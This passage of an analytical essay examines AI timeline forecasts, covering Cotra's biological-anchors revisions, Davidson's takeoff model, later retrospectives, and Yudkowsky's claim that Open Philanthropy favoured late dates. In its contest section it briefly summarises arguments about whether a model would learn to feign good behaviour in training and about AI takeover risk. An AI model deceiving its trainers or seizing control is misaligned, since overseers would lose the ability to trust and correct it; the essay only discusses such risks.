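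She said that her updates came largely from thinking and from talking to people. Her revision is therefore poor evidence that the 2020 report's predictions had failed, since few of them had come due by then. Her account also leaves open the suspicion that she heard from a selected group, because the people she credited, including Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, belonged to the small circle that had long discussed these questions.

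Cotra herself raised the possibility that she was biased towards short timelines. Most of her friends felt that AI was coming soon, and an early date helped to justify careers they had already staked on its risks. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have said they were too early. She admitted that she had been less curious about their objections than she should have been. But she also felt some pressure against shortening her dates, since a large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable.

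The new forecast made little difference to Open Philanthropy's budget, because the organisation already wanted to spend more on AI than it could find good grants for. In theory, Cotra wrote, earlier dates should have moved funds to AI from causes such as pandemic preparedness.

### Davidson's model of partial automation

Davidson was then working on a report about two of Cotra's reasons, investment that responds to success and AI that helps to build better AI. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) describes the report's main lessons. "Takeoff" here means the period from when AI could readily perform 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could readily perform all of them. "Readily" means that firms would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could do so within a year.

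Davidson's model keeps the core idea of biological anchors, that AGI becomes possible once developers can afford the computation to train it. Cotra had projected steady trends in algorithms and hardware, but Davidson made progress in both depend on research spending, which accelerates as AGI gets closer and the profits become obvious.

His other main addition was to let AI do some of the research before it can do all of it. If researchers divide their time equally among ten tasks and AI takes over two, they can spend the freed time on the other eight and get through those 1.25 times as fast. Davidson's estimates were slightly higher. He thought automating 20% of the cognitive work in AI research would speed it up about 1.3 times, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. Faster research produces better algorithms and chips, which increase effective compute and so let the next systems take over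 more of the work. In his simulations, this loop shortened takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

How long takeoff lasts depends on how much more effective compute AGI needs, as well as how fast effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would take 10,000 times as much as AI that could do 20% of tasks. That increase would take almost six years if effective compute grew fivefold each year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold. He expected growth of more than fivefold a year and thought a hundredfold possible. He gave even odds that takeoff would last less than three years, and a 20% chance that it would last more than ten.

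According to Astral Codex Ten, the changes moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. The date moved earlier because Davidson expected progress to speed up on the way to AGI, not because he thought AGI would be easier to build. His median requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about thirty times Cotra's figure for the medium horizon. He still thought AGI unlikely by 2030.

Outsiders could argue for later dates too. With Davidson's encouragement, Kannegieter posted a review that gave five arguments for later medians than Davidson's.

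The report appeared in 2023, after ChatGPT had made early dates more respectable, so a critic could wonder whether Open Philanthropy had held back an awkward result until then. There is testimony that the model existed by December 2021. There is firmer written evidence from August 2022, when Cotra thanked Davidson for his research on how investment speeds up progress. *Ajeya Cotra*, a web page that collects passages about her from Alexander's blog, attributes part of her move to 2040 to reading Davidson's model.

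An Open Philanthropy researcher published earlier dates, partly based on the model, three months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the model existed by the end of 2021, the full report took more than a year to appear. Slow drafting and review could explain the delay, since Cotra's own report had taken sixteen months.

### Checking the forecast growth rates

By 2025 Epoch AI had collected several years of data on the trends that both models projected. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, put Epoch's estimates into Davidson's model. In February 2026 Alexander used this work to ask why Cotra's median now looked too late to him when she had been right about so much else. AI had improved mainly through scaling, as she had assumed, and companies had built the giant data centres her forecast implied.

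Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computation. They made a smaller mistake by leaving out the growing length of training runs, and a large one on algorithmic progress. They had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI put the figure at 3. Altogether, he wrote, they expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it had grown by a factor of 10.7.

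A gap like that compounds quickly. Alexander described the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute multiplies by *g* each year, the number of years needed to cover it is

12 / log₁₀ *g*.

| Assumption | Growth per year (*g*) | Years needed | Starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, as Alexander gives it | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
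| Same, but algorithms at the published 16-month halving | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Same, but algorithms at 3 times a year | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| All of Epoch AI's estimates | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

The first row gives an earlier date than Cotra's median because it holds growth constant, whereas she expected it to slow down. The differences between the rows are more informative than the dates. Correcting algorithmic progress alone accounts for nine of the ten years between the first row and the last.

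The second row separates the error Cotra introduced by adjusting a published estimate from the error in the estimate itself. She used her judgment to lengthen the published halving time of 16 months to between two and three years. If she had used the published figure, her calculation would have given a date four years earlier, but Epoch AI's data imply a much larger correction. The study was also a poor guide because it measured progress on AlexNet's image-recognition task, and later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. According to Alexander, researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for a task as simple as AlexNet's, but had many more left to find at the frontier. Cotra had instead expected narrow benchmarks to overstate progress.

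By 2023, Davidson had less excuse for using a slow rate of algorithmic progress. When describing his report, he cited the 16-month figure and a newer Epoch AI estimate of ten months, and added that language models were, if anything, progressing faster. Yet Crox gives the original model's rate as about 30% a year, which means a doubling in a little over two and a half years.

### Where the retrospective goes too far

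Alexander wrote that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Epoch AI's numbers replace the old ones. But by Crox's own account, those numbers alone move the date only from about 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, he also had to cut the computation required for AGI from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

He made that cut by estimating how much AI could already do. He put the leading systems of late 2024 at roughly 10²⁷ effective FLOP and guessed that they could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model places six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation, so a little over five remain from 2.5%. Adding those to 10²⁷ gives the new requirement. Crox admitted that 2.5% was hard to ground in data and called this the more debatable of the two changes. With both changes, the interactive model gave a date of late 2028. In the scenarios he then built by hand, full automation came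 between 2026 and 2035, with a mean of 2030.

Both writers' figures show that the forecast was much too slow, but they disagree about the size of the original error. Crox says that effective compute had been growing by a factor of about 12 a year and that Davidson's model assumed 2.5, while Alexander gives 10.7 and 3.6. Part of the difference may come from the period each has in mind. In the worked example for the medium horizon, growth averages a factor of about 3.2 a year between 2020 and 2043 but only about 2.5 after 2025.

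Algorithmic progress is also much harder to measure than spending. Nobody observes it directly, so Epoch AI inferred it from how much computation language models from different years needed to reach the same performance. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had few data points, had combined different tests and could not separate better algorithms from better training data. Some improvements work only on the model for which researchers tuned them. Others, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, help large models but not small ones, so a single yearly rate may not mean much. Crox's most cautious scenario assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3. If physical computation still grows by Epoch AI's factor of 3.6 a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 5.4, and an increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes 16 years instead of 12.

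The recent pace also cannot last indefinitely. Crox estimated that, unless growth slowed, the data centres for training and running a leading model would cost close to a trillion dollars by about 2030. If effective compute grew 10.7 times a year until 2030 and 2.5 times a year afterwards, it would complete the twelve orders of magnitude in 2034. That is only two years later than at the constant rate, because most of the growth would happen by 2030.

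In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander quoted a more fundamental objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, and asked whether everyone had missed it. Schneider-Joseph noted that Cotra had estimated how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain by comparing, for instance, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Cotra had discussed a version of this problem in her report, using the example of a forecaster in 1960.

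Faster algorithmic progress makes the problem much worse. Twenty years of progress reduces the requirement about 190-fold at 1.3 times a year, which Cotra's wide ranges could partly absorb, but about 3.5-billion-fold at 3 times a year. Anyone who accepts Alexander's correction should therefore have less confidence in the starting point he applies it to, and the result of about 2032 depends on both the correction and the starting point.

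Alexander also judged Cotra's horizons against measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems by how long a person would need for the tasks they can complete. He concluded that the shortest horizon was ruled out, because systems could already do tasks that take a person hours and were not yet AGI. But METR measures what systems can do once trained, whereas Cotra's horizons concern the training itself. A model trained mostly on short steps may learn to carry out long tasks, as Cotra had come to believe by 2022, so METR's results can't show which of her anchors was right.

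### Is 2050 wrong?

The tenfold rise in economic growth that Cotra's report forecast had not happened by October 2026. This doesn't favour 2050 over much more aggressive forecasts, since the report gave only an 8% chance by 2030 and those forecasts also allowed for a few more years.

Alexander judged the median mainly against other people's forecasts. He wrote that current discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and he was satisfied that 2030 matched the prevailing view. He had helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. If the prevailing view is wrong, then his verdict on the date is wrong too, but that would not affect his finding that one of the inputs was badly wrong.

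Someone who still favours 2050 therefore has to give up Cotra's growth rates and defend the date on other grounds. One is that the methods of the 2020s will stall before reaching AGI, in which case extra computation would help little. Another is that putting a technology to use takes time, which matters under a definition based on economic growth. Davidson expected about ten years between the use of AI in 20% of economic tasks and its use in more than 95%, provided that people kept control of it. Workers would resist being replaced, firms would be slow to reorganise, and officials would hesitate to hand over decisions. He was not confident of this, and very capable AI might overcome such obstacles quickly. But if he was right, AI that could do everything by the early 2030s might not transform economic growth until the 2040s.

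Forecasts published in 2026 vary widely, and some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding as 2029 and his colleague Eli Lifland's as the early 2030s, with superintelligence one or two years later. They have kept revising these dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo reminded readers that the group had promised to update in both directions.

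The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Half of the experts' 80% gives a chance of about 40% by 2050, slightly below the 47% in Cotra's report, although combining medians in this way is only a rough guide.

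| Forecast | Event | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI able to do all cognitive tasks | 2043, or about 2040 according to Crox |
| Crox, 2025 | AI able to do all economic tasks | About 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
| Lifland, 2026 | Full automation of coding | Early 2030s |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

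The institute's standard for AGI was demanding, since the AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The institute has also said that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. So the survey shows that a date near 2050 is still a common view among people asked to think about the question, but it is weaker evidence that the view is correct.

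The people behind Open Philanthropy's original forecasts have since moved to shorter timelines. Karnofsky said in December 2025 that he expected transformative AI much sooner than he had in 2021, and Alexander assumed that Cotra's median date had moved even earlier since 2022. Neither change commits Open Philanthropy, which had said it held no institutional view on AI.

### What an error in the late direction says about bias

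Cotra and Davidson's worst measurable mistake was underestimating how fast AI's inputs would grow, which made their dates later. Someone shaping the numbers to make AGI look closer would have had reason to overestimate that growth. Alexander adds that most of the smaller errors also made the dates later.

How strongly this counts against bias depends on how often biased and unbiased forecasters give dates that are too late. Suppose that unbiased forecasters do so half the time, and forecasters who lean towards early dates do so a quarter of the time. One date that is too late would then halve the odds of bias, so a reader who had put the probability of bias at one half would lower it to one third. These proportions are invented, but they would have to be far more extreme for a single error to settle the question.

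A forecaster can also be biased towards short timelines and still give a date that is too late. For example, the evidence available in 2020 might have pointed to 2060, and loyalty to the cause might have led a forecaster to say 2050. If AGI came in 2035, that forecast would still be too late because of what nobody knew in 2020, and the error would hide the bias. Cotra's decision to lengthen the 16-month halving time is therefore better evidence of whether she was biased than the later discovery that 16 months was too long. She had the study when she made that decision, but she could not have seen Epoch AI's data.

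Counting the reports as separate misses would also be a mistake. Davidson's 2023 model built on Cotra's 2020 forecast and used almost the same slow rate of algorithmic progress. Even his 2021 report on semi-informative priors used the AlexNet study to convert computation into research effort. When three forecasts from one small team rely on the same measurement, an error in it can make them all look cautious.

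## The opposite charge, that Open Philanthropy leaned towards long timelines

In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of a bias towards long timelines. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that had sought money from Open Philanthropy, and he has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He thinks the forecasters arrived at late dates because they believed what their friends and funders found respectable. If he is right, the median near 2050 was biased towards late dates.

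### Who controlled the money

Yudkowsky believed that Open Philanthropy, along with effective altruists in general and those in Oxford in particular, had predicted that AI would arrive too late and had badly underestimated the chance that it would ruin the world. He also believed that these views had controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of better ones. He presented his post as a request for corrections. He had been giving this account in private and thought Open Philanthropy should have a chance to answer it.

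His main examples were Cotra's report, whose median forecast was thirty years away, and Carlsmith's, which put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He remembered Open Philanthropy's staff telling him in person that the two reports were representative, and that MIRI should expect decisions about its funding to be based on roughly those views. He also recalled that leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AI later than she did. The public record supports this at least for Karnofsky, whose median in 2021 was 2060.

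Yudkowsky knew that employees held different opinions, but he thought this mattered little, because an organisation can let people argue for early dates and still spend its money as if the dates were late. He asked whether, before ChatGPT, anyone whose median was under thirty years or who put the chance of ruin above 10% had controlled substantial funds, or whether Open Philanthropy had ever put its reputation behind such a view. He chose that cut-off because he thinks ChatGPT made early dates respectable, so later opinions are weak evidence of how the organisation had formed its beliefs before then.

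He also did not accept a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 as a defence. He compared it to an announcement on a ship that has hit an iceberg. While somebody urges the passengers towards the lifeboats, a man in an expensive suit says that, by his expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking within the week. The man admits the danger but makes the passengers less likely to move.

This comparison assumes that the ship is sinking, which was the point in dispute in 2020. A 10% probability reassures only people who would otherwise have believed a higher one. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky wrote that his range for 2036 had felt like a big bet on rapid progress compared with what most people implicitly thought.

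### The trick that never works

The post relies on Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, for its claim that Open Philanthropy should have known better. In the essay, Yudkowsky objects to the whole method of biological anchors, regardless of the numbers used. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already used the brain's computing power to forecast human-level AI for about 2010, and Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated the mistake with more elaborate arithmetic.

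Yudkowsky's central argument is that evolution and engineers use resources in different ways. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought the brain's computation was no better a guide. In his view, the timing depends on when researchers find a method that works, and knowing how much computation some other method would need does not help predict that. He also distrusted the forecast because, for decades, forecasters had been putting human-level AI about thirty years away.

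The essay gave no median forecast of its own. In the 2025 thread, Yudkowsky summed up his message to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He called her dates too late only because anyone who claims a forecast is predictably wrong should be willing to give the direction of the error.

The fullest defence of the method in the thread came from an AI safety researcher who had worked at CHAI, a Berkeley research centre that Open Philanthropy funded. The researcher considered biological anchors a bad way to predict timelines, but better than any other that people had tried. Cotra had assumed that human designs lag behind natural ones by a similar factor in many fields. The researcher admitted that this pattern was hard to explain from how the designs work, and that its published support was a fragile eight-page document, but said it seemed to hold roughly in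 the few cases people could check. A stronger case would need fixed rules for choosing what to measure, more examples, and a repeat of the comparison with the technology of 1950 or 2000.

Another commenter replied that a very weak argument should hardly change anyone's mind, even if it is the best available. An argument for 2050 is evidence for that date only if it is more likely to turn up when 2050 is right than when some other date is. In odds form, for 2050 against 2030,

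new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the argument if 2050 is right) / (chance of seeing it if 2030 is right).

People can produce a poor argument for 2050 whatever the true date, so the fraction for such an argument is close to one and the odds barely change. The CHAI researcher accepted this but did not think biological anchors were that bad, and gave them a medium chance of being a generally good framework.

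This dispute is about whether Open Philanthropy reasoned well. Even if Yudkowsky is right that its method yields no information about the date, that wouldn't show that anyone leaned towards late dates, because such a method can mislead in either direction. He needs a further argument to explain why the error was towards late dates.

His claim that the dates were bad is also unproven because the event has not happened, as a commenter called titotal pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum. Matthew Barnett replied to Yudkowsky there that his own median was still about 2045 by Cotra's demanding definition, which is based on economic growth.

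Yudkowsky's own record is hard to score. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030, though Astral Codex Ten describes the bet as not totally serious. In December 2022 he wrote on Twitter that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. One commenter took these remarks to imply a median between 2028 and 2030 for AI capable of killing everyone, and guessed that Cotra's report implied a median of about 2056. On this reading, Yudkowsky's forecast does better than Cotra's only if such AI arrives before 2037. The commenter slightly favoured Yudkowsky, putting the chance of that at 55%.

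### What Open Philanthropy did with a thirty-year median

Nobody in the thread seriously disputed that Open Philanthropy had expected AI later than Yudkowsky thought reasonable. The CHAI researcher, who had some inside knowledge of the organisation, agreed that its view around 2020 amounted to a median of about thirty years and a 10% risk of ruin, though this summary left out a great deal. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher long active in effective altruism in Oxford, thought Yudkowsky exaggerated but was right about the direction. Karnofsky now put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%. He accepted that his earlier forecasts might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change had been.

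Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed with Yudkowsky about what followed from the median. He said the possibility of AI arriving early had strongly influenced grants, even if few people thought it the most likely outcome. Many staff believed they could do more good if AI came soon, so they concentrated on that possibility. His impression was that most AI safety funding was aimed at futures in which AI arrived in less than thirty years and the risk was above 10%.

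This is possible even for a funder who thinks early AI unlikely. Suppose the chance of early arrival is *p*, and that a grant does *r* times as much good if AI arrives early as if it arrives late. The share of the grant's expected value that comes from the early case is

*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

If *p* is 10% and *r* is 10, the share is 53%, so such a funder should care slightly more about the early case than the late one. If *r* is 3, the share falls to 25%. The conclusion therefore depends on *r*, and Shlegeris gave no estimate of it.

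Written records support part of his case. Karnofsky's 2016 argument for the AI programme shows that the possibility of early AI was already influencing how the budget was spent. In her question-and-answer session in early 2021, well before ChatGPT, Cotra said that a median of 2032 instead of 2050 would change Open Philanthropy's priorities, and that staff were working on projects that could convince them of much shorter timelines than those in her report.

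Cotra's remark is evidence against the view that Open Philanthropy was comfortable with a forecast of 2050. But critics who suspect a bias towards early dates could also cite it, because she did not mention any matching effort to find reasons for later ones. Looking harder for evidence on one side can bias a forecast even when the researchers judge everything they find fairly. In Cotra's defence, AI arriving earlier than expected would have been much worse for a funder than AI arriving later, so there was a practical reason to look for evidence of early dates first.

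The claim that most of the money went to short-timeline work is less well supported. It relies on Shlegeris's memory, and nobody in the thread sorted the grants by the timelines behind them. That would be hard to do, since much safety research is useful whether AI arrives in ten years or forty.

Shlegeris's answer did not satisfy Yudkowsky. He thought that a funder who tells researchers that AI is probably many years away and won't kill everyone, but pays them to write about it just in case, will get papers that do more harm than good. He argued that researchers who disagree will not get the money, and that those who do get it will know what the funder wants to read. Shlegeris replied that this described the staff's attitudes poorly. He also rejected the comparison with the ship, because the man in the suit had been among the main people preparing for it to sink early.

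Karnofsky disputed that earlier dates would have led to better grants. Between 2016 and 2022, many of the people with the shortest timelines wanted him to fund alignment research more aggressively and put less effort into policy. Some wanted him to spend as much as possible on anything that could absorb money. He thought both would have been mistakes in many cases, even if AI turned out to be a year away. He also knew of very few people whose comparably specific forecasts from that time now looked better than his, and he thought some people with shorter timelines had been too confident.

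Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity is harder to answer. Shlegeris said that Open Philanthropy had used its reputation to encourage people to plan for AI within thirty years, but conceded that this did not contradict what Yudkowsky had written. The CHAI researcher denied that the organisation was trying to promote its beliefs, and thought it published the reports to improve the discussion. But whatever the intent, a reader in 2021 who wanted one number from the best-known report would have got 2050.

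### What people remember

The remaining evidence is mixed, and much of it is recollection, some of it anonymous or about confidential events.

The CHAI researcher remembered asking someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion and getting no answer, because the employee did not want grantees to adapt their views to the funder's. The researcher found this frustrating and argued that the group was too opinionated to be swayed. At least one employee, then, seems to have known of the danger Yudkowsky describes and tried to avoid it. The precaution may not have worked, since applicants could still guess the funder's views from its published reports. The researcher acknowledged that grantees might have conformed anyway, and thought that some communities had deferred to Open Philanthropy a good deal, more for its reputation for good thinking than for its money.

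Another commenter described a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or whom it regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince other people that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. The commenter thought this secrecy strongly influenced what Open Philanthropy believed and signalled to others.

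If this account is accurate, it helps both sets of critics. Those who allege selection can point out that people who took short timelines seriously were close to the organisation two years before Cotra's report. Yudkowsky can say that the public heard a later date than some insiders privately considered plausible. The motive is believable, because Cotra also worried that her report would attract investment in AI. But people can take an early date seriously without expecting it, and the commenter gave neither names nor numbers. The account also doesn't establish that anyone changed a published forecast. MacAskill remembers people around Open Philanthropy expecting AI sooner than the date in Cotra's report, which is consistent with the account, though he was describing 2017.

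One reader of the 2018 story wished that people would more often publish hashes of beliefs they can't make public. A hash is a short code computed from a text. If the text is hard enough to guess, the hash reveals nothing useful about it, but anyone who later sees the text can check that the two match. If the advisers had posted hashes of their forecasts in 2018, they could now prove what they thought then.

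The best-preserved evidence of private opinion comes from Oxford. In 2017 Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute there, ran an exercise in which he and seven colleagues each drew a curve of the probability of AGI over time, without seeing the others' curves. He still had the curves in 2025 and reported each person's median date in a reply to Yudkowsky. The dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The group's median was therefore 2034, only seventeen years after the exercise.

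Ord's figures are strong evidence against the claim that "Oxford EAs" shared a thirty-year median, though one of the eight dates has already passed without AGI. MacAskill, one of the people Yudkowsky had in mind, said that his own dates had been wrong but that he shouldn't be taken to represent the rest of Oxford. However, the institute did not control Open Philanthropy's grants, so its staff's opinions are not the evidence of power that Yudkowsky demanded. Another commenter offered as evidence of public promotion a 2017 report that the institute had helped prepare for Finland's foreign ministry. The report only passed on a survey result, that the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, with a warning about the small sample, and it had nothing to do with Open Philanthropy.

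### Who won the AI Worldviews Contest

The 2023 AI Worldviews Contest is better documented. Open Philanthropy (2023) invited essays on two questions. The first was how likely it was that somebody would develop AGI by 1 January 2043. The second was how likely humanity would be to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI system, if AGI arrived by 2070. Open Philanthropy defined AGI roughly as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at human cost or less.

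The contest ran from March to the end of May. It offered prizes of up to $50,000 for the essays that best informed a panel of judges. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions. Six entries shared $225,000.

Yudkowsky wrote in the thread that Open Philanthropy had predictably given all the money to critics who argued for longer timelines or lower risk. He thought it wanted to look daring by inviting criticism, but would reward only criticism that made its position seem too extreme. Open Philanthropy later moved its own estimates in the opposite direction from those critics.

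The winning entries mostly fit his description. Only Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won with an argument mainly about dates. They reasoned that people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich or kill them soon, so either belief, if widespread, should raise interest rates. Long-term rates adjusted for inflation were low, so investors did not seem to expect transformative AI within thirty years.

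Four of the others argued for lower risk. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to spread suddenly to new areas while its good behaviour does not. David Wheaton gave a chance of under 1% that a model would by default learn to feign good behaviour in training. Michael Cohen argued that systems trained to imitate people would probably not threaten humanity's survival. Alex Bates argued that properly accounting for uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe makes low-risk futures more common than the usual averages suggest.

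The sixth winner, *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, is harder to classify. Freitas-Groff compared AGI with events such as the arrival of a more intelligent species and the invention of other threatening technologies. His estimates of the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the cases, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. But his averages for the share of humanity's resources that AGI would come to control were 16% to 26%. He concluded that the comparisons justified concern but did not support a 50% chance of doom.

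Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 persuasion tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. In that tournament, people with strong forecasting records expected slower progress and less danger than the experts did, so this prize also fits the pattern Yudkowsky described.

How suspicious this pattern is depends on what share of the 135 submissions argued for later dates or lower risk. If half did, and the judges ignored which way a submission argued, the chance that all six winners would come from that half would be about 1.6%. The chance would be 26% if the share were 80%, and 53% if it were 90%. Nobody in the thread gave the true share. It may well have been high, because Open Philanthropy was already more worried about AI than most people, so an outsider who disagreed with it would usually think it too worried.

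A commenter gave another reason to discount the contest, arguing that Open Philanthropy would not have held it if another funder had not collapsed. The Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had announced a similar competition in 2022 but lost its money when FTX failed that November. Later that month, Schukraft (2022) promised a replacement in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Open Philanthropy called it the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's competition and hoped the new contest's much smaller prizes would encourage people who had already started work to share it. The commenter also had the impression that Open Philanthropy was not excited about the entries. The documents confirm where the contest came from, but the rest is the commenter's opinion.

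The contest's origin explains why it took place, but the judges still chose the winners. Timing is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's argument. The judges chose in 2023, after ChatGPT had, by his own account, removed the embarrassment of predicting early dates. If fear of embarrassment had been holding Open Philanthropy back, it should have been more willing by then to reward someone who argued for AGI by 2030. His cut-off also excludes evidence from that period that favours Open Philanthropy, so he can't consistently give the contest much weight against it.

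### Forecasters who were later still

Yudkowsky also suspected the professional forecasters. He thought people who sell forecasts might have worked out that Open Philanthropy wanted to hear disagreement in favor of later dates and lower risk. As an example, he said they had given a 1% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Another commenter checked the tournament report and found that the forecasters had given at least 5%.

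Their forecasts of spending on AI are the best argument against the theory. In 2020, Cotra predicted that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Two years later, the tournament's strongest forecasters expected the largest to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050, less than a third of Cotra's figure for 2025. People trying to please Open Philanthropy would presumably have stayed closer to its published numbers. Open Philanthropy also said it had not specifically funded the tournament.

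Jacob Steinhardt, one of Karnofsky's technical advisers in 2016, had used Open Philanthropy's money to commission AI forecasts from Hypermind, another forecasting company. Those forecasters also underestimated progress. As a check, he had worked with a few AI specialists, and the results surprised them too. The commenter who cited the spending figures concluded that most of the world had simply underestimated AI in the 2020s. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying he should give more weight to the possibility that the forecasters' report was honest but terrible.

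The comparison also weakens his case against Open Philanthropy. Giving in to respectable opinion can make an institution's forecasts too late, but Cotra's published spending figure was far above what respectable opinion would accept two years later.

### Two dates from one spreadsheet

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, used Cotra's model to reach a much earlier date. He told Yudkowsky that he remembered going through her spreadsheet soon after it appeared, changing each input to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. He regards his later work as building on hers, though another commenter found that claim strange. His forum profile mentions a summary he wrote in 2021, *The Master Argument for <10-year Timelines*, which is written evidence of his general view but not of the exact figure.

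His main disagreement with Cotra was over how much computation a transformative model would have needed with the algorithms of 2020. He thought her range should be substantially lower. In the simplified medium-horizon calculation, developers in 2030 can afford about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP but need about 9 × 10³². For the calculation to give 2030, the 2020 requirement would have to be 100,000 times lower, at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 3 × 10³⁴. That is still higher than the 10²⁸ that Cotra gave for her lifetime anchor, so a user can reach 2030 by giving most of the weight to possibilities that her report already includes.

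Yudkowsky saw this as proof that the model was useless. If it could produce 2030 as easily as 2050, he asked, why not admit that forecasters start with an intuition and then look for inputs to suit it? Kokotajlo didn't think he had done this. As he recalled, experimenting with the model had shifted his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people strongly tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said that intuition was still central to his own work. He valued a model because it helped him state and refine his intuitions, and sometimes change them.

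Both can be right. The model does little to change the mind of a user who has already decided on a date, but the user has to state the assumptions needed to reach it. Kokotajlo had to claim that Cotra's central requirement was far too high, which others could then debate.

This flexibility matters more to the charge of fitting than who was right about the date. Alexander got about 2065 from the same model with his own changes, so the dates from three informed users spanned 35 years. An author who wanted 2030 could have got it from the model, which suggests that Cotra, who chose 2050, was not aiming for a short timeline. But the model would also have let an author settle on 2050 because it sounded reasonable.

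### Did social pressure fix the answer?

In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander blamed the late date mainly on one bad estimate, the rate of algorithmic progress. A reader suggested that social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted something else to keep a date that sounded reasonable. The reader accused her only of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceiving anyone.

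As evidence, the reader noted that Cotra and Carlsmith had both later revised their estimates in the direction that opinion around them was moving. Cotra had said that her revision came mostly from thinking and conversation. If few new facts prompted it, there was no obvious reason for it to follow prevailing opinion. But the reader also noted that both revisions came before ChatGPT caused the largest shift in opinion.

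Alexander replied that he became less inclined to believe this as he looked into it. Cotra had relied on what he called the only study of its kind, so she had little freedom to choose another rate. Even if she had adjusted the published figure in the other direction, her date would still have been far too late. The reader answered that her 2022 revision listed about five changes that made the date earlier, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so she must have had several reasonable ways to reach an earlier date in 2020.

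Kokotajlo's experience confirms the reader's point that there was freedom to choose, but that shows only that pressure could have influenced the dates. One would also need to know the direction of that pressure, and most of the people Cotra heard from thought her dates were too late.

Yudkowsky's answer is that the staff were earnest but failed at the difficult task of forming beliefs unaffected by "what plays well with our funders and friends". In his account, they settled on views that balanced the disapproval of everyone whose approval they wanted. A date near 2050 would then be a compromise between friends who expected AI in ten or fifteen years and respectable outsiders who thought the subject ridiculous.

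There is some evidence that Open Philanthropy cared about appearances. A commenter pointed to its published account of an early grant to MIRI, in which the funder said it could have given between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chose the lowest amount partly because of the signal a larger grant would send. The same commenter had heard a rumour that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks when staff interviewed them. A funder that considers its reputation when it sets the size of a grant might also do so when it publishes a forecast. But the grant was a decision about how to treat a controversial organisation, and nobody has produced a similar document showing that concern for reputation affected a timeline forecast.

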